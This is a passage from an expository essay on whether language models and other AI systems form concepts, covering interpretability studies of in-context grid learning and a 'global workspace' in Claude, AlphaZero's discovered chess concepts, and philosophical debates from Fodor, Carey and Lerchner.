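*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the list, a model can predict "bird" the next time it reaches "apple". Consecutive words in the list are always neighbours on the grid, so a model that copies this way will make valid moves without representing the grid.

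Copying takes two attention operations:

1. When the model first reads "apple bird", a previous-token head (one of the many attention units in a layer) adds information about "apple" to the activations for "bird". The key that a later layer stores for "bird" can then record that it came after "apple".
2. When "apple" comes up again, an induction head compares its query with the stored keys, finds the tokens that came after "apple", and uses their values to make "bird" more likely.

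Arditi reproduced the grid in Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy reached about 0.90 after roughly a thousand tokens. Switching off the 32 heads that behaved most like induction heads reduced accuracy to about 0.40. Switching off the top 32 previous-token heads reduced it to about 0.30, while switching off 32 random heads left it at about 0.85.

Removing the induction heads left the grid intact, but removing the previous-token heads destroyed it. Arditi thinks this is because previous-token heads mix each word's activations with those of the word before it, which is always a neighbour. After many steps, a word's average activations therefore include some of each neighbour's. Suppose ten words are arranged in a ring and their vectors start at right angles to one another, so that any two have a similarity of 0, where 1 means the same direction. Adding the average of its two neighbours' vectors to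 each vector raises the similarity to 0.67 for neighbours and 0.17 for words two steps apart, and leaves it at 0 for the rest. When Arditi did the same with sixteen random vectors, one round of mixing produced the grid.

Park and colleagues had considered copying, but only by an ideal copier that never fails after a word has appeared once or twice. Real attention heads may improve gradually. They also moved a word's activations to another word's position on the plot. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent without the change. The plotted directions therefore affect the predictions, but the change may only have caused the copying heads to process one word as if it were the other.

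Arditi's account is also incomplete, as the post acknowledges. Previous-token heads work from the start of the text, so it is unclear why the grid takes so long to appear.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying is only part of the explanation. They alternated stretches of a grid walk and a ring walk over the same sixteen words, and found both shapes in the model's activations, in directions at right angles. They then computed the average difference between the activations on grid walks and on ring walks. Adding five times this difference during new ring walks moved the model's preferences about 45 per cent of the way towards the grid, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

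Some of their other evidence is weaker. They transferred late activations from a grid walk to a ring walk, and the model then favoured grid neighbours that had never been adjacent in the ring walk. But late activations largely encode the next prediction, which the model could have made by copying from the grid walk. Their energy measure, on which lower is better, also rose from 0.785 with a short text to 0.828 with a long one, so it doesn't confirm what the plots seem to show. The model probably relies mostly on copying in this task, with some representation of the overall structure alongside it.

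A model may also do well during a run by using something it learned in training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traced several mechanisms in a two-layer transformer, one of which pooled the earlier tokens and used the result to retrieve a table of probabilities memorised in training. Likewise, a chatbot that gives good advice about a new card game may be using what it learned about similar games. How the activations change during a run also depends on the task. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found a consistent change in ordinary language and grid tasks, but not in tasks that give the model a few worked examples.

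### A map that models could hardly use

A person who had worked out the grid could answer other questions about it, such as which word is two rows below "apple". Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can do this. They call a representation deployable if it helps cause the model's response, and inert if it is present but does not affect the response. A deployable representation is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in situations unlike the one that produced it.

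The first experiment slightly changed the original task and used four models with public weights. When the walk stood at the beginning of the model's own answer, the models reliably continued it with a valid word. When it stood in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the answer, they did much worse. Yet their activations matched the grid about equally well in both cases. We would expect this from copying, because after the formatting tokens the current token is no longer a word from the walk.

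In a harder task, the models read a walk and then several examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two rows below it. They had to apply the rule to a new word. Even on the small grid, where the models did best, they got only about 40 per cent right. When Lepori and colleagues instead gave the models each word's coordinates, some got more than 75 per cent. Those models could work out the rule, so their main difficulty was using a map they had to infer from the walk.

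Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which write out their reasoning before answering. These models did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. All four date from 2025, and later models may do better.

### The words a model is ready to say

These experiments show that a representation can form during a run and remain largely unused. To describe what a model needs to use one, we need a way to tell which contents of the activations are available to the rest of its processing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for these contents in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

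They started from what a model is ready to put into words. If we change the activations at one layer slightly, the change passes through the later layers and alters the scores of possible next words, both immediately and further on in the text. In any single text, the effect depends on what the model happens to be doing, so they averaged it over a thousand texts:

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final/∂*h*.

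Here *h* is the vector at the chosen layer, and *h*_final is the last layer's vector at the same token or a later one. Combining *J* with the weights that turn *h*_final into scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The tokens whose directions score highest at a given moment are those the model is disposed to output at some point, even if it never does. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens.

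Researchers used a lens, a tool that reads words from a model's activations, on the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then swapped how strongly the activations pointed towards "spider" and "ant", without changing anything else, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

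Swapping the answers took effect later in the network than swapping the animals, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then works out the number of legs. This is evidence against another explanation, that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the answer "8" and the model does not reason from one to the other.

A single swap can also change the model's answers to several different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. This comes closer to meeting Evans's demand for recombination than the evidence from the Othello model, whose states concerned only discs on a board. However, across four kinds of concept, including months and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the lens had barely detected the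 original concept.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these findings with global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain runs many specialised processes separately, and a person becomes aware of information when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts the control of breathing, which happens without our awareness, with a plan to go shopping, which we can describe and reason about. They claim a similarity of function and take no position on whether Claude experiences anything. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, mention that the paper was still changing while they discussed it with Anthropic, partly in response to their questions.

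Several results support the idea of a workspace. The model can report what the lens shows, and it can put a concept into the workspace when asked. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange" as the model copied the sentence. The workspace also has a small capacity, because the lens showed only about six words at a time as the model read a list of unrelated words.

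The directions that the lens finds also have far more influence than their share of the variation would suggest. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of each concept into two parts. The part made from lens directions accounted for 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. In a test where the model thought of something and then named it, swapping this part for another concept's brought the new word into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

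This workspace occupies a band of middle layers that information moves through once per token, whereas the brain's workspace depends on signals travelling back and forth. The lens shows only which concepts are active, not how the model combines them. It might list "dog", "bites" and "man" without indicating who bit whom.

### Present in the activations or used in a thought

The most useful experiment for separating these began with eight short passages, including one in Spanish. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens directions. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and identified a French sentence as out of place.

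"Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks. So even a concept the model is ready to name may play no part in what it is doing. Information about Spanish must still have guided the continuation, but in some other way.

A second experiment shows the model bringing information into the workspace when a task requires it. Claude can continue a text and break its lines at the right width, which requires some record of how long the lines are. The lens showed no numbers during this task, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not affect the line breaks. When Claude was asked how many characters were in a line, the swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked for the first letter of that number, the swap changed its answer from F to S.

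The model can use information that doesn't pass through the workspace. Its line-breaking mechanism uses the length of the line, much as a thermostat uses the temperature. But when the model names the first letter of "forty-six", it is much closer to using a concept in a thought, because it could do the same with any other number.

Claude acquired all these concepts in training, so the experiments show how a model uses concepts rather than how it forms them during a run. A combined test would teach a model an unfamiliar grouping in the text, look for that grouping in the workspace, and check whether swapping it affects many kinds of answer. The lens in its main form wouldn't work for this test because it covers only concepts with single-token names. Researchers could instead use an existing word, as Park and colleagues did with "apple", but they would have to distinguish its new meaning from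 its old one.

### Does a concept have to last?

Suppose a model passed such a test. When the conversation ends, the software can delete the keys and values, and the next conversation will start from the same weights. If acquiring a concept means changing in a lasting way, a critic could say that the model never acquired one.

Human working memory is temporary too, which supports the claim that using a concept can be brief, but not the claim that acquiring one can be. Someone who works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in her head holds 21 in mind for a moment, then 42, and soon forgets both. Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Claude Opus 4.5, where the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. The person did think of 21, but she had the concept of 21 before she began and will still have it tomorrow.

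A better comparison is with a party guest who learns a card game, plays it all evening and forgets it by morning. While playing, she could recognise a trump card, plan around it and explain it to a latecomer, so she acquired the concept of a trump and later lost it. A conversation with a chatbot usually involves many runs, one for each reply, so a concept introduced early can also stay available for hours. That seems long enough to count as having the concept, if the model can use it to answer new questions later in the conversation.

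The guest's brain changed, so she may pick the game up faster if she plays again next week, but a model with fixed weights gains nothing from one conversation that it can use in another. A company can also run the same weights in thousands of conversations at once, only one of which contains the game. The concept therefore belongs to the model together with the stored state of that conversation, for as long as the state exists, and it would be misleading to attribute it to the model alone.

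### Written reasoning and saved notes

Software can make the change last longer by saving the text and supplying it again later. The model computes practically the same keys and values from the same text, so it can work out again whatever it worked out the first time. But it must repeat that work each time the text is supplied.

A note that states the result would save a later run that work. Lepori and colleagues' models did much better when the text gave them the coordinates, and the two Gemini models made almost no mistakes. However, the later run would be receiving a description of the grid rather than discovering it. Writing can also do some of what the workspace does within a run. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the strongest lens directions and found that Claude's accuracy on maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

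The model also has to write a correct note. When Lepori and colleagues asked the Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk, the models often but not always mentioned a grid of the right size, and the scoring didn't check whether they had put the words in the right places. Without written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse, but Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did substantially better.

Saved text can therefore preserve a concept if the model can put it into words and the software supplies those words when they are needed. It can't preserve a structure that the model represents but can't describe. Saving the keys and values would preserve that structure, but a representation that was inert when saved would still be inert when reloaded.

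## What separates forming a concept from receiving and applying one?

Two hypothetical systems store the same map of six places joined by passages and use the same method to find routes. Each can work out which places connect and the shortest route between them, including routes nobody has asked about before. Both then receive reports about a different network linking the same six places, specifying which of the fifteen possible passages exist. One system draws a new map from the reports, but the other keeps using its old one.

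Wu uses this example to show that a system can use a map perfectly without being able to make one. Before the reports arrived, the two systems would have answered every question about the old network identically, so longer testing on that network could not have revealed the difference. Both might even have made their own maps, with one later losing the ability.

Similarly, a language model might apply the concept of an animal faultlessly without being able to form a comparable concept now. Wu claims that success in using the map doesn't rule out that a real model is like the system that keeps its old map, but doesn't claim that any real model is.

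### Six rules for sorting devices

Wu's other example concerns categories. A device may have a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, in any combination, which allows sixteen kinds of device. One of six rules decides which kinds belong to a category. Two systems both start with the rule "trigger and charge" and apply it perfectly. They then receive labelled examples from a new category. The six devices below are enough to identify any of the rules:

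| Rule | Charge only | Gate only | Gate, shield, charge | Trigger only | Trigger, shield, charge | Trigger, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger and charge | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Trigger or gate, plus charge | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Trigger and no shield | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trigger or gate, and no shield | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Charge and no shield | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
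| At least two of trigger, gate and charge | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the device with a gate, a shield and a charge belongs to the category, and the one with a trigger and a gate does not. Only the rule "trigger or gate, plus charge" fits both examples. A system that eliminates the rules that don't fit will find it, and can then classify the ten kinds of device it hasn't been shown. The other system is given the same examples but keeps applying its old rule.

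If that second system is given a program that reads and installs written rules, someone can type "trigger or gate, plus charge" and the system will sort every device correctly. It has acquired something new, but it still can't work out a rule from examples. Neither system originates a concept in the strict sense, because the labels identify members of the category.

Learning from examples doesn't guarantee that a system can choose useful examples either. Wu imagines two learners that may each ask about sixteen devices. One asks about every kind once. The other asks sixteen times about the device with no parts at all, which all six rules exclude, so it learns nothing. A system can also learn a rule and lose it when its memory is reset. Wu collects these distinctions in a table, which in simplified form reads:

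| Evidence about a system | What it supports | What needs further support |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to one thing across varied presentations and uses that response | It can recognise the thing across such variations | It can learn to recognise new things |
| It applies a rule or map by a method known to work | It can handle cases that nobody has tested | It can discover the rule or map |
| It repeatedly acquires rules from full descriptions | It can learn and apply a rule that someone states | It can find a rule from examples |
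| It repeatedly acquires rules from sufficient examples | It can learn from examples within that range | It can choose what to observe |
| It keeps and reuses what it learned after an interruption | It can retain it under those conditions | It can retain it for longer, or under other conditions |

The rows describe separate abilities, so they don't rank systems by intelligence. A system can retain a concept for years without being able to form one, or be good at forming concepts and retain none of them.

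Wu applies the table to Othello-GPT, the transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of Othello moves. The computer scientist Andrew Ng took their results as evidence that language models build models of the world and, in a qualified sense, understand it. Wu accepts that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves, which is evidence of application. Training produced the representation, so it is also evidence of what training can do. But none of this shows, and Ng did not claim, that the finished model could work out the rules of another game from examples of play, choose informative moves to try, or remember the new game afterwards.

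Wu only needs the failing system to be possible, so the objection that Wu designed it to fail would work only against a claim about a real model. In everyday life, we infer from a student's skill with one map that she could learn another, because we know how people usually come by such skills. We have less reason to assume that a trained network could learn another map, since the training program that adjusted its weights may no longer be running.

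### Fodor's puzzle

The learner that succeeded had all six rules from the start and only had to pick one. Jerry Fodor thought that learning a concept must always work this way, and concluded that nobody learns concepts.

*The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) describes the sort of experiment he had in mind in 1975. People see objects that differ in a few features and try to work out which belong to a category. On the usual account they search through hypotheses built from basic concepts such as "and", "or" and "not". Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, give the transcript of a symposium at which Fodor restated his argument:

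1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about it and testing them.
2. Nobody can learn a primitive concept (one without simpler parts) in this way, because she would need the concept to state the hypothesis.
3. Most concepts are primitive.

It follows that people don't learn most of their concepts. Most critics attacked the third step, arguing that everyday concepts do have simpler parts. Fodor told the symposium that he no longer needed that step. To learn the concept of a bachelor, someone has to confirm that it applies to unmarried men. But to consider that hypothesis, she must be able to think about being an unmarried man, and anyone who can do that already has the concept. The argument therefore also covers concepts with definitions.

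Fodor accepted that people acquire concepts. He thought that experience might cause a concept to appear without providing evidence for it, as in imprinting, where a young animal becomes attached to whatever it sees first. In principle, a pill or a blow to the head could have the same effect. By 2008 he was willing to say that perhaps no concepts are innate, because ordinary biological processes could produce them all.

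Fodor's conclusion is compatible with a purely physical account of how concepts are acquired, since a blow to the head is a physical process. But few people would say that someone who got an idea from being hit on the head had formulated it, so the puzzle is useful for asking which processes count as forming a concept.

### Learning without guessing first

Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, reject both the claim that hypothesis testing is circular and the claim that learning requires it.

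They imagine a dancer who missed the class on Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight parts. She watches the others and tries to describe the sequence to herself, correcting her mistakes each time they dance it. Eventually she is missing only one part. She watches again and realises that the dancers "cast up" just before the final turn. She is now certain what the sequence is, but she hasn't yet put all eight parts together in one thought. She has a new concept when she does so, after she has already gathered all her evidence for it.

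Suppose instead that she forms the full description but watches once more to check it. Fodor would say that she already had the concept before she finished learning it. Margolis and Laurence reply that learning can take time and that acquiring the concept can be one stage of it, so she can acquire the concept before she finishes learning it.

They also describe learning that involves no hypotheses. Someone who knows about swans and the colour black may form the concept of a black swan the first time she sees one. A logic student can acquire the concept of a valid argument from a teacher's definition. A mental mechanism might detect that two properties usually occur together and automatically form a concept for the combination. Unlike a blow to the head, each of these reliably produces a concept that fits what the person has seen or heard.

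All of these cases build concepts out of ones the learner already has. Margolis and Laurence use the concept of a zebra as their example of a primitive concept, and they borrow Fodor's own theory of what makes it a concept of zebras. On that theory, zebras reliably activate the concept. A horse may activate it by mistake, but only because zebras do. To acquire the concept, a person needs something in her mind that connects it to zebras in this way.

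When someone first meets a zebra, she records its shape and stripes under a new mental label. She also assumes that something beneath the surface makes it the kind of animal it is, so she will stop calling an animal a zebra if she finds out that it lacks the right inner nature. She was born with a general way of forming concepts of animals. If she had met lions instead, the same process would have given her a concept of lions.

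Fodor answered that the learner in the zebra example has learned some facts about zebras and acquired the concept only as a side effect. He pointed out that the ancient Greeks' false theory that stars were holes in the heavens still allowed them to think about stars. Margolis and Laurence reply that people may acquire some concepts by luck, but this doesn't show that they acquire all concepts that way. In the zebra example, the information is accurate and the process that records it has the function of producing such concepts. *origins of concepts* (2020) similarly treats learning a concept as producing a new representation of a property through processes sensitive to evidence.

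Margolis and Laurence's account seems a good answer to the claim that learning is impossible, but it leaves the boundaries of learning vague, and they admit that they have no definition of learning. The account also assumes a lot, because the learner starts with perceptual abilities and the idea of a hidden essence.

Jean Mandler, a psychologist who spoke at the symposium, tried to work out how little an infant would need to form concepts. She proposed about sixteen innate spatial notions, such as going up, contact and containment. Infants attend to what things do and redescribe what they see in these terms. A first concept of an animal could be something that starts moving without being touched, moves rhythmically and reacts to other things from a distance. Mandler believes that a seven-month-old looking at a dog thinks "animal", and that "dog" comes later. Infants form these concepts by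 describing what they see rather than by guessing, which avoids Fodor's circle, but their first concepts are still combinations of innate ones.

### Words before meanings

Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, claims that children and scientists acquire concepts they previously had no means of expressing. She believes infants start with rich innate representations of objects, agents and small or approximate numbers, but nothing that represents exactly seven. Her explanation of how they acquire that concept, called bootstrapping, starts with words that have hardly any meaning.

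A two-year-old may recite "one, two, three, four" the way she might recite the alphabet. All she knows about the words is their order, so Carey calls them placeholders. Over the next year and a half or so, the child connects the first few words to sets she can already represent. "One" goes with any set that matches a single remembered object, and "two" with any set that matches a pair. Eventually she notices that the next word in the list goes with a set that has one more object, and concludes that this is true of every word she can count to. "Seven" then means one more than six, although none of her earlier representations picked out exactly seven.

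Carey describes a similar change in how schoolchildren understand matter. Many begin with a single notion of heaviness that mixes weight and density. They may say that a grain of rice weighs nothing, then have to explain how fifty grains can weigh something. The formula "density equals weight divided by volume" helps them little at first, because they have no separate concepts of weight and density to put into it. In one course, pupils study boxes of dots, in which the number of boxes stands for volume, the number of dots for weight, and the number of dots per box for density. Seeing that boxes of the same size can hold different numbers of dots helps pupils understand how objects of equal size can differ in weight.

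The children didn't originate these concepts, because adults supplied the number words, the formula and the boxes. Scientists sometimes have to make their own placeholders. Johannes Kepler coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever came from the sun and moved the planets, when he could say little else about it. He spent years filling in the details by comparing it with light and magnetism. Carey calls *vis motrix* an ancestor of Newton's concept of gravity.

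The weakest point in this account is the leap from the first few number words to all the rest. Fodor could ask how a child can conclude that each number word means one more than the word before it unless she could already think that thought. Carey answers that some of the information was already implicit in how the child's mental processes worked. When the child compared two sets by matching their members, for example, her mind followed rules about number that she had no symbols for. Bootstrapping gives her symbols for this implicit information.

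This would be a real physical change even if Fodor were right that the child could, in some sense, already express the result. Before the change, the information affected only one process. Afterwards, there is a state that other processes can use too, and the child can think about seven eggs or seven days. This resembles the difference between Claude using the length of a line to place a line break and being able to answer questions about that length.

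### Is the stock of concepts hidden in the weights?

Training a network by gradient descent doesn't fit Fodor's description of learning. In the case Saxe and colleagues analysed, the group of animals appeared without the network or the training program first having to frame the hypothesis that animals form a group.

A network doesn't have the weights that group animals together until training has produced them, so it doesn't need to have the concept already in order to learn it. This holds even if, as a defender of Fodor could argue, every setting of the weights is a hypothesis and the training examples are the evidence, because the network represents such a hypothesis only by having those weights.

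Training can only produce what the network's design allows. Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, define a concept by the complete, possibly infinite, set of data in which it appears. They argue that, by this definition, an ordinary feed-forward network can't capture the concept of an even number, however many weights or examples it has, because it can only divide its inputs into a finite number of regions, whereas odd and even numbers alternate forever. They argue that transformers and networks with loops could in principle encode any concept that a computer program can define, though current training methods would not find them all.

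Achille and Soatto also describe a learner that comes close to Fodor's picture. This learner, which E. Mark Gold studied in 1967, has a fixed list of concepts and always chooses the first one that fits the data so far. Suppose its list begins with multiples of three, even numbers and multiples of four. If someone tells it that 4 belongs to the category, it chooses even numbers. If it then hears that 6 does not, it moves on to multiples of four. Gold proved that such a learner eventually settles on the right concept, provided that the concept is on the list and the data would eventually distinguish it from the others. But it may never be able to tell that it has settled, and it can't learn anything that isn't on the list.

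A language model's possible weights form a far longer list of this kind. The weights of Llama 3 70B fill about 1.1 trillion bits, so training in effect selects one file out of 2 to the power of 1.1 trillion. Someone could say that Fodor's innate concepts are simply contained in this space of possible files.

But this makes "innate" mean very little. A blank notebook could hold any novel of the right length, but it doesn't already contain those novels. Margolis and Laurence similarly distinguish between a concept that exists from the start and one that is only a possible arrangement of innate parts. Before training, a network may have no state that groups animals together and can be used by later layers. If training produces one, the network has acquired a concept, even though the range of things it could have learned is no wider than before.

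The mathematics of learning therefore answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't explain where the range of possible concepts came from. Carey makes a related complaint about psychologists' models of category learning, which rely on features whose origin they don't explain. The complaint also applies to Saxe's network and to Hopfield networks, because their trainers supplied the features or the patterns. It applies less to language models, which start from tokens of text.

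### Chess concepts that nobody taught

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became a stronger chess player than any human by playing against itself. Its makers supplied the rules, the goal of winning, the network design and a method for searching possible moves, but no human games to study.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the trained network's activations. The program's knowledge of openings developed rapidly around when probes could first recover many of these concepts. A successful probe doesn't show that AlphaZero used a concept. But if it did, it had originated a concept that people already knew, one that was original to the system but not new to the world.

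In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people did not already have. They defined a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. This definition is looser than one that requires the network to be able to use the concept in thinking.

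They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for a direction along which the chosen line scored higher at every step. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations are (1, 3) and then (2, 4) along the chosen line, and (2, 1) and then (3, 2) along a rejected one. The direction (0, 1) gives scores of 3 and 4 for the chosen line, against 1 and 2 for the other. Schut and colleagues preferred directions that used as few neurons as possible. (For plans that prevent something, they looked for a direction along which the chosen line scored lower.)

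Next they tested whether another program could learn each candidate. They found positions that illustrated it and chose a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the best moves. Requiring such a student removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The student trained on some of the positions and was tested on others. It improved much more than a student that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which suggests that the positions illustrating a concept had something in common that a learner could use.

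Finally, they checked whether each direction was new. They recorded the network's activations for positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and kept a direction only if the activations from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than those from the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining directions. The test shows that a pattern fits AlphaZero's play better than human play, which is weaker than showing that no human has thought of it.

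### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied those puzzles alongside AlphaZero's lines, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

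| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give it a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12. That looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for thirteen concepts with this mix of rises and falls. The gain is still unlikely to be pure chance, but it is less certain than the published figure suggests.

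It is also unclear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general. The student programs had a comparison group that trained on random positions, but the grandmasters had no such group, so the results can't separate learning a particular concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

In a puzzle that illustrates one of the concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance had weakened the black king's position, and in one line White could later give up the queen and come out ahead. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines and two afterwards.

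Yet Schut and colleagues find it hard to state what this puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept. The positions might share an idea that has no name, or only a statistical resemblance. The tests don't show which, because they involve teaching from the positions rather than changing the direction inside AlphaZero to see whether it stops finding such plans.

This is still better evidence that a system originated a concept than a feature in a language model is, because the language model's training text is full of people using the concepts in question. Nobody gave AlphaZero examples of these plans or labelled the positions that called for them. The evidence is weaker that these plans are concepts in the full sense. They group different positions and influence a student's choice of moves, but nobody has shown that AlphaZero can combine them freely or use them for anything other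 than playing chess.

### Programs, puzzles and proofs

DreamCoder, an earlier system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, makes it easier to see what is new. The researchers gave it a basic programming language and a set of tasks, each specified by examples, and it wrote short programs to solve them. After solving some tasks, it looked for pieces that its solutions had in common and added the useful ones to a library, so that it could use each piece as a single step in later programs. In tasks about lists of numbers, it built an operation that kept only the items passing some test, used that to find the largest number in a list, and then wrote a program that sorted lists.

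Nobody supplied DreamCoder with the operation for finding the largest number. But every operation in its library is short for a longer program in the original language, so Fodor could say that the system still could not express anything new. The library did enable it to find solutions, because a sorting program written entirely in the original language would have been so long that DreamCoder had practically no chance of finding it. The library also lasts from one task to the next, unlike a concept that exists only in the context of a single conversation.

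Wu discusses a related approach to ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few inputs with their correct outputs and must produce the output for a new input. In some systems entered for the 2024 ARC Prize, a language model proposed programs and other software checked them against the examples. Nobody stated the rule, so success is evidence that these systems can acquire rules from examples. Wu credits the whole system, including the search and the checking, rather than the model alone. The puzzle-setter still chose the examples, so these puzzles don't test whether a system can decide what to observe. To test that, a researcher would have to put the system in an unfamiliar setting and let it act.

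An AI system could prove an important theorem using only concepts that mathematicians had already defined. It would have discovered something, and perhaps formed many new ideas in the sense of whole thoughts, without originating a concept. A new definition would be more direct evidence of originating one, but only if neither the problem nor the training text contained it, which is hard to check.

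A definition doesn't usually let mathematicians state anything they couldn't state before. They could replace "prime number" everywhere with "whole number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide exactly". The concept is still valuable because it picks out something that many theorems depend on. A better test of a machine's definition would therefore be whether the machine, or anyone else, later uses it to solve problems other than the one that prompted it. Proof-checking software can't test this, since it accepts any correct proof, even one about a pointless definition.

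## Does a concept require experience or a living body?

Some philosophers and scientists think concepts grow out of conscious experience or belong only to living things. By "experience" they mean feeling or perceiving something, as when a person sees red or has a toothache, and not merely taking in data. They would deny that a machine had formed a concept even if it invented a definition that mathematicians used for decades. If they are right, a system could group things, recombine its representations and draw conclusions without having any concepts.

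In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner defends the link between concepts and experience. He works at Google DeepMind, though the conclusions are his own and not the company's. He argues mainly against computational functionalism, the theory that running the right computation is enough to make a system conscious, but he starts from a claim about how concepts form.

### From red things to symbols

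Lerchner argues that forming a concept is an active physical process that uses an organism's energy. To form the concept of red, the organism first has to experience red things. It then discards the differences between those experiences and keeps what they have in common. The concept is the resulting state of the organism's nervous system.

A program can do something that looks similar. Given the colours of a million pixels as lists of numbers, it can find a cluster of similar lists and calculate its centre. Lerchner replies that this centre is only a compressed address in a space of numbers, and that the cluster would be a concept of red only if the program had an experience of red that the grouped instances share. He would presumably say the same of the archetypes in a Hopfield network, or of the group of animals in the network that Saxe and colleagues analysed.

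Someone who has the concepts of red and of a whale can imagine a flying red whale without ever having seen one. Lerchner grants that AI systems follow the rules for such combinations flawlessly, but he thinks they have no concepts to combine.

Lerchner's next premise is that someone has to assign physical states to symbols, a step he calls alphabetization. A transistor may settle at 5 volts on its own, much as a marble settles in a bowl, but 5 volts counts as a 1 only if someone has chosen a finite set of symbols and decided which physical states belong to each. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation if both voltages count as the same symbol.

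Lerchner illustrates this with a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on how the voltages are interpreted, the series is a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices. Voltages of 1, 3 and 2 could stand for the notes C, E and D or for prices of 101, 103 and 102 dollars. Nothing in the voltages favours one interpretation over another. He concludes that a physical process becomes a computation only when a mapmaker, an experiencing agent who already has concepts, links the process's states to those concepts.

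Functionalists think that physics gives rise to computation, and computation to consciousness. On Lerchner's account, physics gives rise to experience, experience to concepts, and people who have concepts then create computation. Lerchner concludes that computation can't explain where consciousness comes from, because someone must already be conscious to create it.

He therefore distinguishes simulating a process from instantiating it. A system simulates a process when its physical tokens change in step with someone's concepts of that process. It instantiates the process when the same physical dynamics occur in it. A graphics chip can simulate photosynthesis in detail without making any glucose. A mechanical heart actually pumps blood, but it doesn't release the hormones a living heart does.

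But thinking may be more like adding than like making glucose. A calculator that "simulates" a sum gets a real answer, because getting the answer only requires producing the right result from the inputs. Lerchner objects that functionalists who compare thought to information in this way assume what they need to prove. He is right, but his own comparison with photosynthesis assumes the opposite. Which comparison is better depends on what a concept is, and therefore on his first premise.

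### Is the conclusion already in the definition?

The first premise, that nothing counts as a concept without an experience behind it, implies that an unconscious machine has no concepts, whether or not computation needs a mapmaker. But Lerchner asserts this premise more than he argues for it, and someone who defines concepts by their role in thinking has no reason to accept it. For the dispute to be about more than the word "concept", he would have to identify something that only experience can contribute to the grouping.

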